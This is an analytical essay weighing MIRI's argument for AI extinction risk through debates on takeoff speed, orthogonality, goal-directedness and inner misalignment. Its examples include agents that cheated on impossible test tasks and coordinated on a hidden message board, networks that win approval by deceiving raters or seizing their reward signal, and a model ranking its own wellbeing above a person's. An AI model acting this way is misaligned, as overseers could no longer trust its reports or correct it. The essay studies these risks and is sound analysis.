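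Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, took a different view in the conversations that MIRI published in late 2021. He expected AI to become very powerful, but continuously and visibly. He thought that before anyone built an AI that transformed the world, someone would have built a slightly worse one that changed it slightly less, because many firms would profit from doing so. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 per cent growth a doubling takes about 23 years, so even in this "slow" takeoff, world output would grow faster than it ever has.

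Yudkowsky doubted that the economy would give such a warning. He thought regulation and slow adoption could hold back output until AI was able to kill everyone. He also expected some abilities to arrive abruptly, as when a modest change to an ape's brain produced a species that went to the Moon.

The two men found one prediction on which they differed, which was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16 per cent, and Christiano gave it less than 8. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, but mainly on how fast AI would progress. A Google DeepMind system had reached the silver standard a year earlier, the sort of intermediate step Christiano expected.

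### Can thought replace experiments?

Many critics object that some problems can't be solved by thought alone. Researchers running a drug trial have to wait to see how patients respond, however clever the researchers are. If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for results, making the thinking instant would only double its speed.

Soares replied in 2015 that many experiments can be sped up, and that he found it hard to believe a team running a thousand times faster than normal wouldn't outperform an ordinary one, not least because it could invent better tools. That is a good reason to expect an advantage, but it doesn't show how large the advantage would be. The objection is therefore more relevant to k than to the premise, since waiting for experiments could make superintelligence take many years to develop without preventing it.

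Better judgement can also reduce the number of experiments a project needs. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this directly by giving AI models eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each run had 40 hours on one high-end processor. The study recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

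The best expert used 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, to reach a comparable score (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human. Among the leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that.

Other results from the experiment are less dramatic. The quality of the models' final answers has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. When the researchers hid the scoring method from two of the models, as is often the case in real research, those models' efficiency roughly halved. An AI grader found no component that was new to the literature in 540 of the models' final submissions, but the human experts' submissions contained none either. The tasks evidently reward skilful recombination of existing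 components, so they can't show whether AI is worse than people at inventing something new.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Eight small tasks cover only a fraction of a company's research programme. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examine its internal data and interview about fifteen employees. The main finding, reported by Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, was that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

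The estimate is rough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that different analyses of the index give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

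Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers.

A doubling of progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If each normally supplies half the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total (½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2). Cotra allows for algorithms improving two to three times as fast.

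Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, so that

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computers, tripling the rate then takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Since discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, Cotra estimates roughly ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a twelvefold boost to their productivity. The two numbers are close, but Cotra's depends on a simple formula and the other on the staff's own impressions.

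### Which side the measurements favour

So far takeoff looks more like Christiano's version than Yudkowsky's. AI sped up research well before it could do research alone, and METR found that it still could not make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a jump when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models also improved two to three times as fast as others. That is a sharp acceleration, but far from an overnight leap to superintelligence. The evidence is less favorable to Hanson, because so much of the acceleration seems to come from a company using its own AI.

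Christiano also expected people to see takeoff coming, but the evidence for that is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that the result surprised so many people, including METR's own team. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the underlying pace had not changed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that measurement is also becoming more difficult.

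None of this shows how large k is. Progress could have doubled because k = 0.5 and the full series sums to 2, in which case AI research will stay about twice as fast and no explosion will follow. But it could also have roughly doubled because k = 1.1 and the first two terms sum to 2.1, in which case the growth has barely begun. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though its analysis of bottlenecks is redacted. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the findings as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, and as moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow.

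Jaffe and Sherburn tried their own numbers in two existing models of the feedback loop. In one, the AI Futures Model, choosing experiments better can be enough to make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. With their numbers, this happens in 88 per cent of simulations, up from 51, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. In the other, by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, the loop sustains itself under most plausible assumptions if AI does all the research. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call both exercises naive extrapolations, but the results suggest that the last few human researchers could slow the process considerably, and that automating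 their jobs could matter more than all the automation before it.

### Does the argument need a fast takeoff?

Critics of MIRI's *The Problem* object that its case relies on a fast takeoff. They have some grounds, since *The Problem* says that systems with human-level generality are "likely to quickly result in" superintelligence. The reviewer in The Argument made a similar complaint about the 2025 book.

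The school replies that the argument works at any speed, and it is right about this premise. AI doesn't need to improve itself to run on faster hardware, be copied, or escape the limit that the birth canal puts on the size of human brains. Even if k stays at 0.5 permanently, human engineers who keep working on AI for another thirty years can still take it far beyond their own abilities. Carlsmith's version of the argument doesn't depend on a very fast rise in abilities either.

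The speed of takeoff matters more to the later premises than to this one. A slow takeoff might give people time to learn from the failures of weaker AIs, and it makes it less likely that one AI would have nothing of comparable ability to oppose it. Someone who expects a slow takeoff can therefore accept that superintelligence is coming and still find Soares's 95 per cent much too high.

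## Premise 2: a superintelligence will pursue goals, and they could be any goals

Premise 2 combines two claims that people often treat as one. According to the orthogonality thesis, a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The other claim, that a superintelligence will be goal-directed, is a prediction about which minds companies will build. A critic can accept either claim without the other. Someone might agree that a highly intelligent machine could care only about paperclips, but expect companies to build nothing but excellent translators and bridge designers. Someone else might expect companies to build goal-directed agents, but think the most intelligent of them would be kind.

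### Weak and strong orthogonality

In its weak form, the thesis is only that such minds could exist. In the edited *AGI Ruin* that MIRI hosts, Yudkowsky applies it to any "compact" goal, meaning one that does not need an enormous description. The reasoning is that a planner needs a way to predict what each action would lead to and a way to rank the results. If someone changes the ranking, a route-finding program that looks for the fastest road can look for the prettiest one instead, using the same map.

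The strong form adds that a mind with a strange goal is no harder to build than any other, apart from any difficulty in the goal itself. Arbital, a reference site many of whose entries Yudkowsky wrote, illustrates this with aliens who offer people a fortune for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. An AI that valued paperclips for their own sake would face the same engineering problems, and its goal being pointless would not make them harder.

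Careful statements of this premise use the phrase "almost any goal" because there are exceptions. A mind whose goal is to stay stupid can't remain very intelligent for long, and one that aims to destroy itself won't survive to pursue anything else. These exceptions give little reason for optimism, because they don't rule out goals that are bad for people.

The paperclip maximiser proves less than its fame suggests. Under the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, it shows that intelligence alone does not guarantee kindness, and under the strong form, that an engineer who tried to build one would face no special obstacle. Neither form implies that anyone is likely to build one, since companies do not choose goals at random.

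In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought it technically much easier to build a machine that values only calculating the digits of pi than one that values human welfare, so the first superintelligence might well have a goal like calculating pi unless people made a special effort. This argument was more persuasive in 2014, when many people pictured programmers writing the goal by hand. A network trained on human writing is not obviously more likely to end up caring about pi than about people. Premise 3 covers whether training gives it the right goals.

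### Would a wiser mind be a better one?

An old objection to orthogonality is that a mind wise enough to discover everything else would also discover what is good, and then do it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has defended a cautious version of this view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a blog post about the book of the same name, he urges everyone to read the book but doubts that an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice". He had written earlier that anyone who accepts this practical version of the thesis can't regard education as a means of moral improvement. Replying to a reader, he put the thesis in human terms as the belief that a PhD doesn't make anyone less likely to become a Nazi. He was sceptical of its strong forms.

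The school replies that an agent can know what is good without being moved by it. A con artist, for example, may understand trust better than his victims do and use that understanding to cheat them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to understand human morality very well, and if there are moral truths, it might know those too. But a paperclip maximiser that had proved killing to be wrong would still rank its plans by how many paperclips they would produce.

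Some philosophers would dispute this because they think nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling some pull against it. But a single exception is enough for the weak form of orthogonality to survive, so the objection succeeds only if this pull affects every possible mind and always outweighs whatever else the mind wants.

Aaronson's practical doubt is harder to dismiss. Education may improve people because they start out with some sympathy for others, which knowledge can extend or correct. An AI that plays only Go has no such sympathy, but a language model learns from an enormous record of people arguing about right and wrong. *Dialogue*, a conversation with the safety researcher known as Davidad, discusses the thesis that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the leading models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped what it means to be good. If that is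 right, intelligence and goodness could be separable in principle and still tend to occur together in the machines companies make. The school can answer that grasping what is good is again a kind of knowledge. How a model acts when being good conflicts with its other goals would be better evidence than what it understands.

Two agents can build the same factories for entirely different ends. A reader on Aaronson's blog confused the means with the ends in another objection, arguing that goals can't be so separate from everything else because making paperclips and curing disease both require a large industrial base and materials research. Aaronson pointed out that this overlap is instrumental convergence, the idea behind premise 4.

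### What the school means by wanting

In the school's usage, a chess program wants to win. It defends its queen from attack, and if its opponent blocks one route to checkmate, it finds another. Assuming that it wants to win is the best way to predict its moves.

Many critics object at this point. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, does not doubt that a crafty, sentient AI "hellbent on destroying humanity" could do it, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. The philosopher Maarten Boudry has a related worry, and thinks that understanding goals and interests takes the knowledge of psychologists and biologists as well as machine-learning experts. Without it, Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?*, people risk projecting their outlook as evolved creatures onto machines that nobody has built yet. This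 is a fair warning against assuming that an AI would be jealous or enjoy domination, but it has less force against the behavioural definition, which does not assume that an AI has evolved motives.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, used to make this objection. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which was never released. His main argument there was that an AI could not want to kill everyone unless it had wants, and that it was far from clear that AI had any. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he puts his old arguments among those that come to mind first and that people who have studied the subject already have answers to. He thinks someone who still holds such a view should at least be able to respond to those answers.

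Gowers now defines wants as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", and he puts the probability that AI has them at "basically 100%". Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* (2026), quotes both remarks and sets out Gowers's estimate of the risk as a product:

P(doom) = P(AI has wants) × P(it wants to kill us, given that it has wants) × P(it can, given both)

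The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 helped convince Gowers. According to Cheung, OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a cybersecurity test in which perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Training had made the agents very persistent, so those with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat. One noticed that it could leave messages for others in a shared store of software, and about 1,200 agents ended up on the message board that grew from this.

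An agent that finds a way round a dead end is doing just what the school calls wanting. But these agents worked so stubbornly to pass a test that someone had given them. The incident settles the first term of Gowers's product and is much weaker evidence about whether an AI will have lasting aims of its own.

### Why success at long tasks should bring it

The school expects AI to want things more as it takes on longer tasks. Soares made the case in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a forum post written when AI was poor at large engineering projects and at writing novels with a lot of foreshadowing. AI also showed little that looked like desire, and Soares claimed that the two were "more-or-less the same fact". He argued that long projects keep running into obstacles, and that a system that switches to a new target at every obstacle will not reach its original one.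 A system that reliably succeeds must therefore contain something that keeps steering it back. Soares found this connection almost tautological, and he thought that wanting comes in degrees.

The system also cannot avoid this by writing out the whole plan beforehand. Soares gives the example of a biologist running twenty experiments, each of which depends on earlier results. If each experiment has ten possible outcomes, a complete plan has to cover 10²⁰ sequences of results. It is far easier for the system to reason as it goes.

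In the comments on the same post, Paul Christiano doubted that a system good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" must itself want X, since it might answer just as well about Y. Another comment called the argument sleight of hand. If a system pursues whatever goal its prompt gives it, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt, but arguments for AI risk depend on wants that people can't control.

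A third commenter used Soares's chess example against him, pointing out that a chess program does nothing to stop a player who flips over the board or swaps the pieces. If the program does not want to win, then planning far ahead does not require wanting. If it does want to win, then we can infer little from this kind of wanting about how a machine will behave outside its game.

The school's defenders replied that a whole system can pursue a goal even if the language model inside it has none of its own. A program that repeatedly asks the model for the next step towards some target will steer towards it as a goal-directed agent does. One sympathetic reader was also wary of an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, because designing a working fusion plant without being able to test anything would require it to foresee obstacles and plan around them at least as well as an agent could.

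These replies show that someone will probably build systems that pursue goals, but a system can pursue a goal for an afternoon and then stop. One commenter noted that the danger depends heavily on how far into the future a system's goals extend. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were persistent, as Soares would have expected, and they got their task from outside, as Christiano would have expected. Most of the disagreement is now about whether training systems on longer and longer tasks will give them goals that persist after the task ends.

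That is difficult to test. One sceptic in the thread gave a 70 per cent chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that readers would prefer, at least half the time, to a random novel from an American bookshop. The sceptic thought AI could probably do this while remaining a mere tool. Another commenter replied that nobody knew how to measure whether a system was a tool, and that this was almost the whole disagreement.

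### Money pumps and coherence theorems

The school has a second, more mathematical reason to expect goal-directed AI. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and always pays a cent to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay a cent to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It then has A again but is three cents poorer, and it will make the same trades again if offered them. Philosophers call this a money pump.

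An agent with consistent preferences avoids the trap. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, one can give every outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …

Each p is the probability of an outcome and each u is its utility. Suppose a concert has utility 10 for someone, a film 6 and staying at home 0. A ticket that gives an even chance of the concert or an evening at home has an expected utility of 5, so this person chooses the film.

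The conditions include transitivity, which rules out circles like the one above, and completeness, which requires the agent, given any two options, to prefer one or consider them equally good. Writers in the school inferred that a powerful AI would waste little, and would therefore behave more and more like something that maximises a utility function.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, thinks these theorems prove much less than they seem to. Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes a common argument for AI risk, that a very intelligent system with even a slightly wrong goal will plan against people, and treats it as a concern about long-term goals in particular. The theorems do not show that an AI will have such goals, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser if its utility function assigns 1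 to the exact history in which it twitches as it does and 0 to every other history, yet it threatens nobody. Even the victim of the money pump can be described as a maximiser, since they might simply enjoy swapping. To predict anything dangerous, the school has to add the assumption that the AI cares about the state of the world.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to a different part of the argument, completeness, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Suppose an agent has no preference between two jobs, A and B. If A's pay rises by a dollar, making it A+, the agent prefers A+ to A but still has no preference between A+ and B. The agent therefore doesn't find A and B equally good, since the extra dollar would then make it prefer A+ to B. No single utility function fits these preferences.

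An agent with gaps in its preferences could swap A+ for B, then B for A, and lose a dollar. It can prevent this by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up A+, it refuses A. So an agent can avoid every sure loss of this kind without maximising expected utility. Thornley hopes to use such gaps to build agents that do not resist being switched off.

Ordinary life also suggests that the danger of money pumps is overstated. People have inconsistent preferences and can still do things as difficult as putting telescopes into orbit, partly because few traders look for cycles in their preferences to exploit. An AI could likewise be extremely competent at the problems it meets, even if it would be incoherent on problems it never encounters.

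Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, pressed Yudkowsky on the underlying idea in MIRI's conversations of late 2021, and the two returned to it in public comments that MIRI reprinted in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky's "consequentialism", meaning reasoning that picks actions for their results, was precise enough to predict anything. He compared it with the financier George Soros's theory of reflexivity and asked for an impressive prediction that had been derived from consequentialism in advance.

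Yudkowsky thought this was like asking Newton to show that calculus had produced some valuable object. He saw probability theory and calculus as tools for reasoning, and thought the proper question was how anyone knows that a real system comes close to the abstraction. Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense. On Yudkowsky's own terms, though, the theorems can't settle how closely a trained network resembles an ideal maximiser. People have to find that out by examining networks.

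### Many services instead of one agent

Even if goal-directed superintelligence is possible, companies might not need it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that general intelligence could arrive as a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task. One service would develop new services, so AI could speed up its own progress without any single agent rewriting itself. Drexler's example of a service that could become superintelligent and stay safe is translation, which requires broad knowledge of the world but remains a bounded task.

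Drexler also argued that if any level of intelligence can serve any goal, as the school claims, it can serve small ones, such as finishing a translation by noon, which give little reason to seek power. The theorems about rational agents don't rule this out, because even a trivial agent can satisfy their conditions.

In item 8 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues against bounded systems on the grounds that the best methods for solving the problems people want solved will also solve others, just as any system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. That is a good reason to think narrow abilities will not stay narrow, but Drexler wants to limit the task rather than the ability. A translation system that could also design a weapon is dangerous if someone asks it to design one, or if it has acquired aims beyond translation. The car analogy does not show that it will acquire such aims.

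Drexler accepted that AI services would bring many risks, since they could help malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build. He also argued that agents with general intelligence offered no compelling value over services. Companies now compete to sell general-purpose agents, which is evidence against this, though customers still mostly use them for individual tasks.

In the 2021 conversations, Ngo suggested several other ways to get useful work from AI without building a dangerous agent. People might build an AI that helps with alignment research but can't make long-term plans in the world, or one that proposes plans and leaves people to carry them out. They might also constrain an AI's reasoning, or have it aim for plans with certain properties, such as deference to a human user, instead of outcomes in the world.

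Yudkowsky rejected the first idea outright. He thought that alignment research good enough to save the world required a powerful system, so asking a safely weak one to do it was like asking for "nonwet water". He also saw little gain in having people carry out an AI's plans themselves. A plan for building tiny machines might include megabytes of instructions that no human could check, and it would be just as deadly if people carried it out. If the plans were weak enough to be harmless, the system would be "strategically isomorphic to a rock". In Shah's summary, Yudkowsky's answer to the remaining ideas was that such systems are possible, but the restrictions tend to weaken the reasoning that makes an AI useful, so the first AGI will probably not be built that way.

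Shah agreed that reasoning about consequences is the frightening part and that people will build systems that do it, but he was more optimistic. He thought an AI that only states its plans becomes lethal only when a plan is too complicated for the people executing it to see where it leads. Limiting an AI in this way does not remove the danger, but it raises the level of intelligence at which the danger becomes fatal, perhaps beyond the level people need to make the world safe. Shah also thought that an AI's goals might turn out good enough without much effort, and he expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest projects.

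This reflected different expectations about how AI would progress. Today's systems might be long lists of shallow rules of thumb. Shah expected the rules to deepen gradually until they amounted to planning, and took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change. If Shah is right, premise 2 can still come true eventually, but people will first have years of experience with systems that are only partly goal-directed.

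### Do real models become more consistent?

Two recent experiments looked for consistency in actual networks, and they seem at first to disagree. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have stable preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes and asked each model, for many pairs, which of the two it preferred. They also swapped the order of the options, because models often favour whichever comes first. Then they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and fitted these to the answers with the formula

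P(model picks x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The model should pick each outcome half the time when their average utilities are equal, and should pick the one with the higher average 84 per cent of the time when the averages differ by as much as the combined spread.

The formula fitted larger and more capable models better. Circular preferences, which a money pump exploits, also became rarer, with a probability below 1 per cent in the largest models. Choosing by coin flip would produce a circle in a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are circles. When the question was open-ended instead of a choice between two outcomes, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o, for instance, put its own wellbeing above that of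 a middle-class American.

The school would predict this trend, which counts against the idea that a language model is a tool with no leanings of its own. But answering a survey consistently is far from pursuing a goal. A model could have learned how a consistent person would reply, and the survey didn't test whether it would look for another way when obstructed. The design also treats an even split as indifference, so it is poorly suited to finding the gaps in preference that Thornley described.

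*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele and colleagues, measured consistency in what models do wrong. The experimenters gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the mistake a model makes on average, and variance is how much its results scatter from one attempt to the next. A machine competently pursuing the wrong goal should err mostly through bias, like an archer whose arrows all land in the same spot to the left of the target. The study defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

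The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about safety. On all of them, models failed more incoherently the longer they spent reasoning or acting. Larger models tended to fail more coherently than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often equally coherent or less so. The experimenters also trained small networks to imitate a program that steps downhill on a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned what to aim at sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The study concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

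That conclusion is less comforting than it sounds, because incoherence is measured as a share of the error and can rise while the model gets better. Suppose a model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 1. Its total error is 10, and 10 per cent of it is incoherent. If a better model cuts the squared bias to 1 and leaves the variance alone, the total error falls to 2 but the incoherent share rises to 50 per cent. The better model is closer to its target on average and no more erratic. The experiment also measured failures at tasks people had set, whereas Soares's argument is about what it takes to succeed at them. The results are still some evidence against the view that greater intelligence by itself makes a network a single-minded agent, since a steady hidden goal ought to show up in errors on long tasks, and those errors were mostly inconsistent.

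## Premise 3: present training methods will instil the wrong goals

If a superintelligence could have almost any goal, a great deal depends on which goals its training instils, and the school expects the wrong ones for two reasons. Yudkowsky has argued since the 2000s that human values are so complicated that a nearly correct description of them could still lead to disaster. More recently the school has stressed inner misalignment, in which a trained system pursues something other than what its training rewarded. If training normally has that result, developers can't reliably give an AI even a simple goal, let alone one as complicated as human values.

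### The fragility of value

People value friendship, freedom, curiosity, fun and much else, and nobody has a complete list. A powerful AI working from an incomplete list would give up everything missing from it to get slightly more of what was on it. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) recounts Yudkowsky's example of an AI with every human value except a dislike of repetition, which might find one perfect moment and repeat it for ever.

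Whether one omission ruins everything depends on how values combine. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide among ten things that people value, and the worth of the future is the geometric mean of the ten amounts:

worth = (x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀)^(1/10)

The best plan gives each thing 10 units, and the future is worth 10. An AI whose goals omit one of the ten gives it nothing, so the product is zero however well the AI provides the other nine. If values instead add up with diminishing returns, so that the worth of the future is the sum of the ten square roots, then leaving one out and sharing its units among the other nine reduces the total by only about 5 per cent. The boredom example assumes something close to multiplication, which is plausible there because an endlessly repeated moment seems nearly worthless, but nobody has shown that all human values work this way.

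Yudkowsky has since explained why the 2025 book makes little of this argument. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says current technology is too poor to produce such a near miss, for example an AI that cares about love, happiness and fun but not music. He expects training to get some of these values roughly right for the situations it covers. When the AI then maximizes its rough versions in new situations, he expects the result to be far from what anyone hoped.

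### Many goals, the same behaviour

MIRI's researchers divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment is choosing a goal that would be safe for a superintelligence to pursue. Inner alignment is getting the chosen goal into the machine. Stories about genies, in which people regret what they wished for, illustrate the outer problem. They think developers are a long way from being able to give a machine any goal they choose, so they consider inner alignment the more basic problem.

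Inner alignment is difficult because training adjusts a network according to what it does, and different goals can lead to the same actions. Suppose a company trains an assistant on 10,000 questions and human raters mark each answer right or wrong. Training could produce a network that tries to tell the truth or one that tries to say whatever the raters will approve of. If the raters know the answer to every question, both networks score 10,000, so training has nothing to correct and the company can't tell from the scores which one it has. It finds out only when someone asks a question where the true answer differs from the one the raters would approve.

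If the raters are wrong about 2 per cent of the questions, the truthful network scores 9,800 and the approval-seeking one still scores 10,000, so training favours the wrong network. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that human raters make regular, predictable mistakes, so a system that learns to predict their marks perfectly has learned their mistakes too. A sufficiently capable system could also get high marks by deceiving the raters or taking over the process that produces the marks.

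This shows that a bad goal is compatible with the training scores, but not that training will produce one. Carlsmith objects that some of the school's worry is only that too many functions fit any limited set of data, which is true of all machine learning. Countless rules fit any collection of labelled cat photographs, yet image classifiers usually recognise cats in new photographs. The school therefore needs some reason to think that training will work less well for goals than for recognising cats, and its main evidence is human evolution.

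### The evolution analogy

Natural selection favours genes that lead to more copies of themselves, including copies carried by relatives. Biologists call this simple criterion inclusive genetic fitness. Selection for it shaped the human brain over millions of years, yet people do not make it their goal to maximise the number of copies of their genes.

They have appetites instead. A liking for sweet things led our ancestors to ripe fruit, which supplied scarce calories, and a liking for sex led to children. As long as people lived roughly as their ancestors had, satisfying these appetites was a good way to pass on genes.

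Then people became clever enough to change their circumstances. They invented sucralose, which is much sweeter than sugar but provides almost no calories, and contraceptives, which allow sex without children. Their appetites were the same, but satisfying them no longer had the effect for which selection had favoured them. Learning about that effect made little difference to people's behaviour, and even evolutionary biologists use contraception like everyone else.

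In the analogy, training corresponds to natural selection and the score to fitness. The AI ends up with drives that correlated with high scores during training. Once it is intelligent enough to create options absent from its training, it finds its own equivalent of sucralose, and the world that best satisfies its drives may have no people in it. The school does not claim to know what those drives would be. MIRI's researchers point out that nobody watching early primates could have predicted that their descendants would prefer ice cream frozen to melted.

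### The sharp left turn

The analogy also suggests that a long period of good behaviour may be a poor guide to how an AI will behave later. In 2022 Soares coined the term "sharp left turn" for the point at which an AI's abilities carry over to new situations but its trained good behaviour does not. Yudkowsky states the principle in *AGI Ruin*: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

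He finds the same pattern in human history. By his reckoning, farming began about 40,000 years into the 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and even then people's behaviour still served genetic fitness fairly well. Technology, including contraception, later advanced quickly, and many of the conditions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness failed at about the same time. Yudkowsky expects that a rapid gain in an AI's abilities will similarly break many safeguards at once.

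Yudkowsky also offers a reason why abilities should carry over better than values. If an AI wrongly believes that a bridge will hold, the bridge falls, and training corrects both that belief and the faulty reasoning behind it, which improves the AI's beliefs about other structures. There is essentially one right answer to how the world works, and every failed prediction pushes the AI towards it. But valuing approval more than truth does not cause a prediction to fail. Many incompatible sets of values are internally consistent, and outside the cases that people check, nothing pushes an AI from one set to another. He adds that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which is how brains that evolved on the savannah could get people to the Moon, and that he knows of no similar core for alignment.

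The asymmetry between how training corrects beliefs and how it corrects values is real, but narrower than the slogan suggests. Raters do correct bad values whenever those values lead to an answer the raters can see is bad. Training also corrects an AI's beliefs about human values, as it does its other beliefs, because an AI that keeps misjudging what people will object to will make worse predictions. Yudkowsky's argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would want what people want, but not that it would know what they want.

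### Is training like evolution?

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two machine-learning researchers, attacked the analogy between evolution and AI training in 2023. Pope's essay *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* argues that natural selection shaped the genome, while most of what a person knows and wants comes from learning during life. For most of prehistory, nearly everything people learned was lost when they died. Culture then let them pass their learning on, and Pope thinks this explains the sudden leap in human abilities. He argues that AI training doesn't waste learning in this way, because it directly adjusts the network that will do the work. Belrose and Pope also stressed the control held by developers, who can read and change every weight and run the same AI in any situation they like, none of which natural selection could do with a brain.

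Another difference is that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have made them care about it directly, as Carlsmith (2025) points out in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*. A language model, however, learns what honesty and harm are from human writing before anyone trains it to be an assistant, so later training can attach its motives to those concepts.

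Some critics think training is more like selective breeding than natural selection. The forum post *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes this comparison, gradient descent being the method a program uses to adjust a network's weights. A breeder, unlike nature, has a result in mind and can look at each generation before choosing the parents of the next. Dogs are an encouraging example, since people bred them for companionship and they do seem attached to people. MIRI's researchers prefer the example of a tiger trained not to eat people. The tiger has learned to connect certain acts with certain consequences, but if the trainer forgets to feed it, hunger may prove stronger than that connection.

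Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training differs from evolution but think the differences make matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book, they note that the human genome has only about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes, with which to specify an entire brain. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and the simplest way for such a small genome to achieve this was to build people who really were good friends. Training, by contrast, adjusts a network's billions of weights directly, so the network has room for an enormous number of separate patterns of friendly conversation and need not contain anything that amounts to friendship.

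This argument can also support the opposite conclusion, because if training can convey far more detail than a genome can, it can also convey far more about what people want. The argument also weakens the original analogy, since making it means granting that selection gave people some values that others are glad they have. Evolution still shows that a process can select very strictly for one thing and produce minds that want another, but a single case can't show that this happens 95 per cent of the time.

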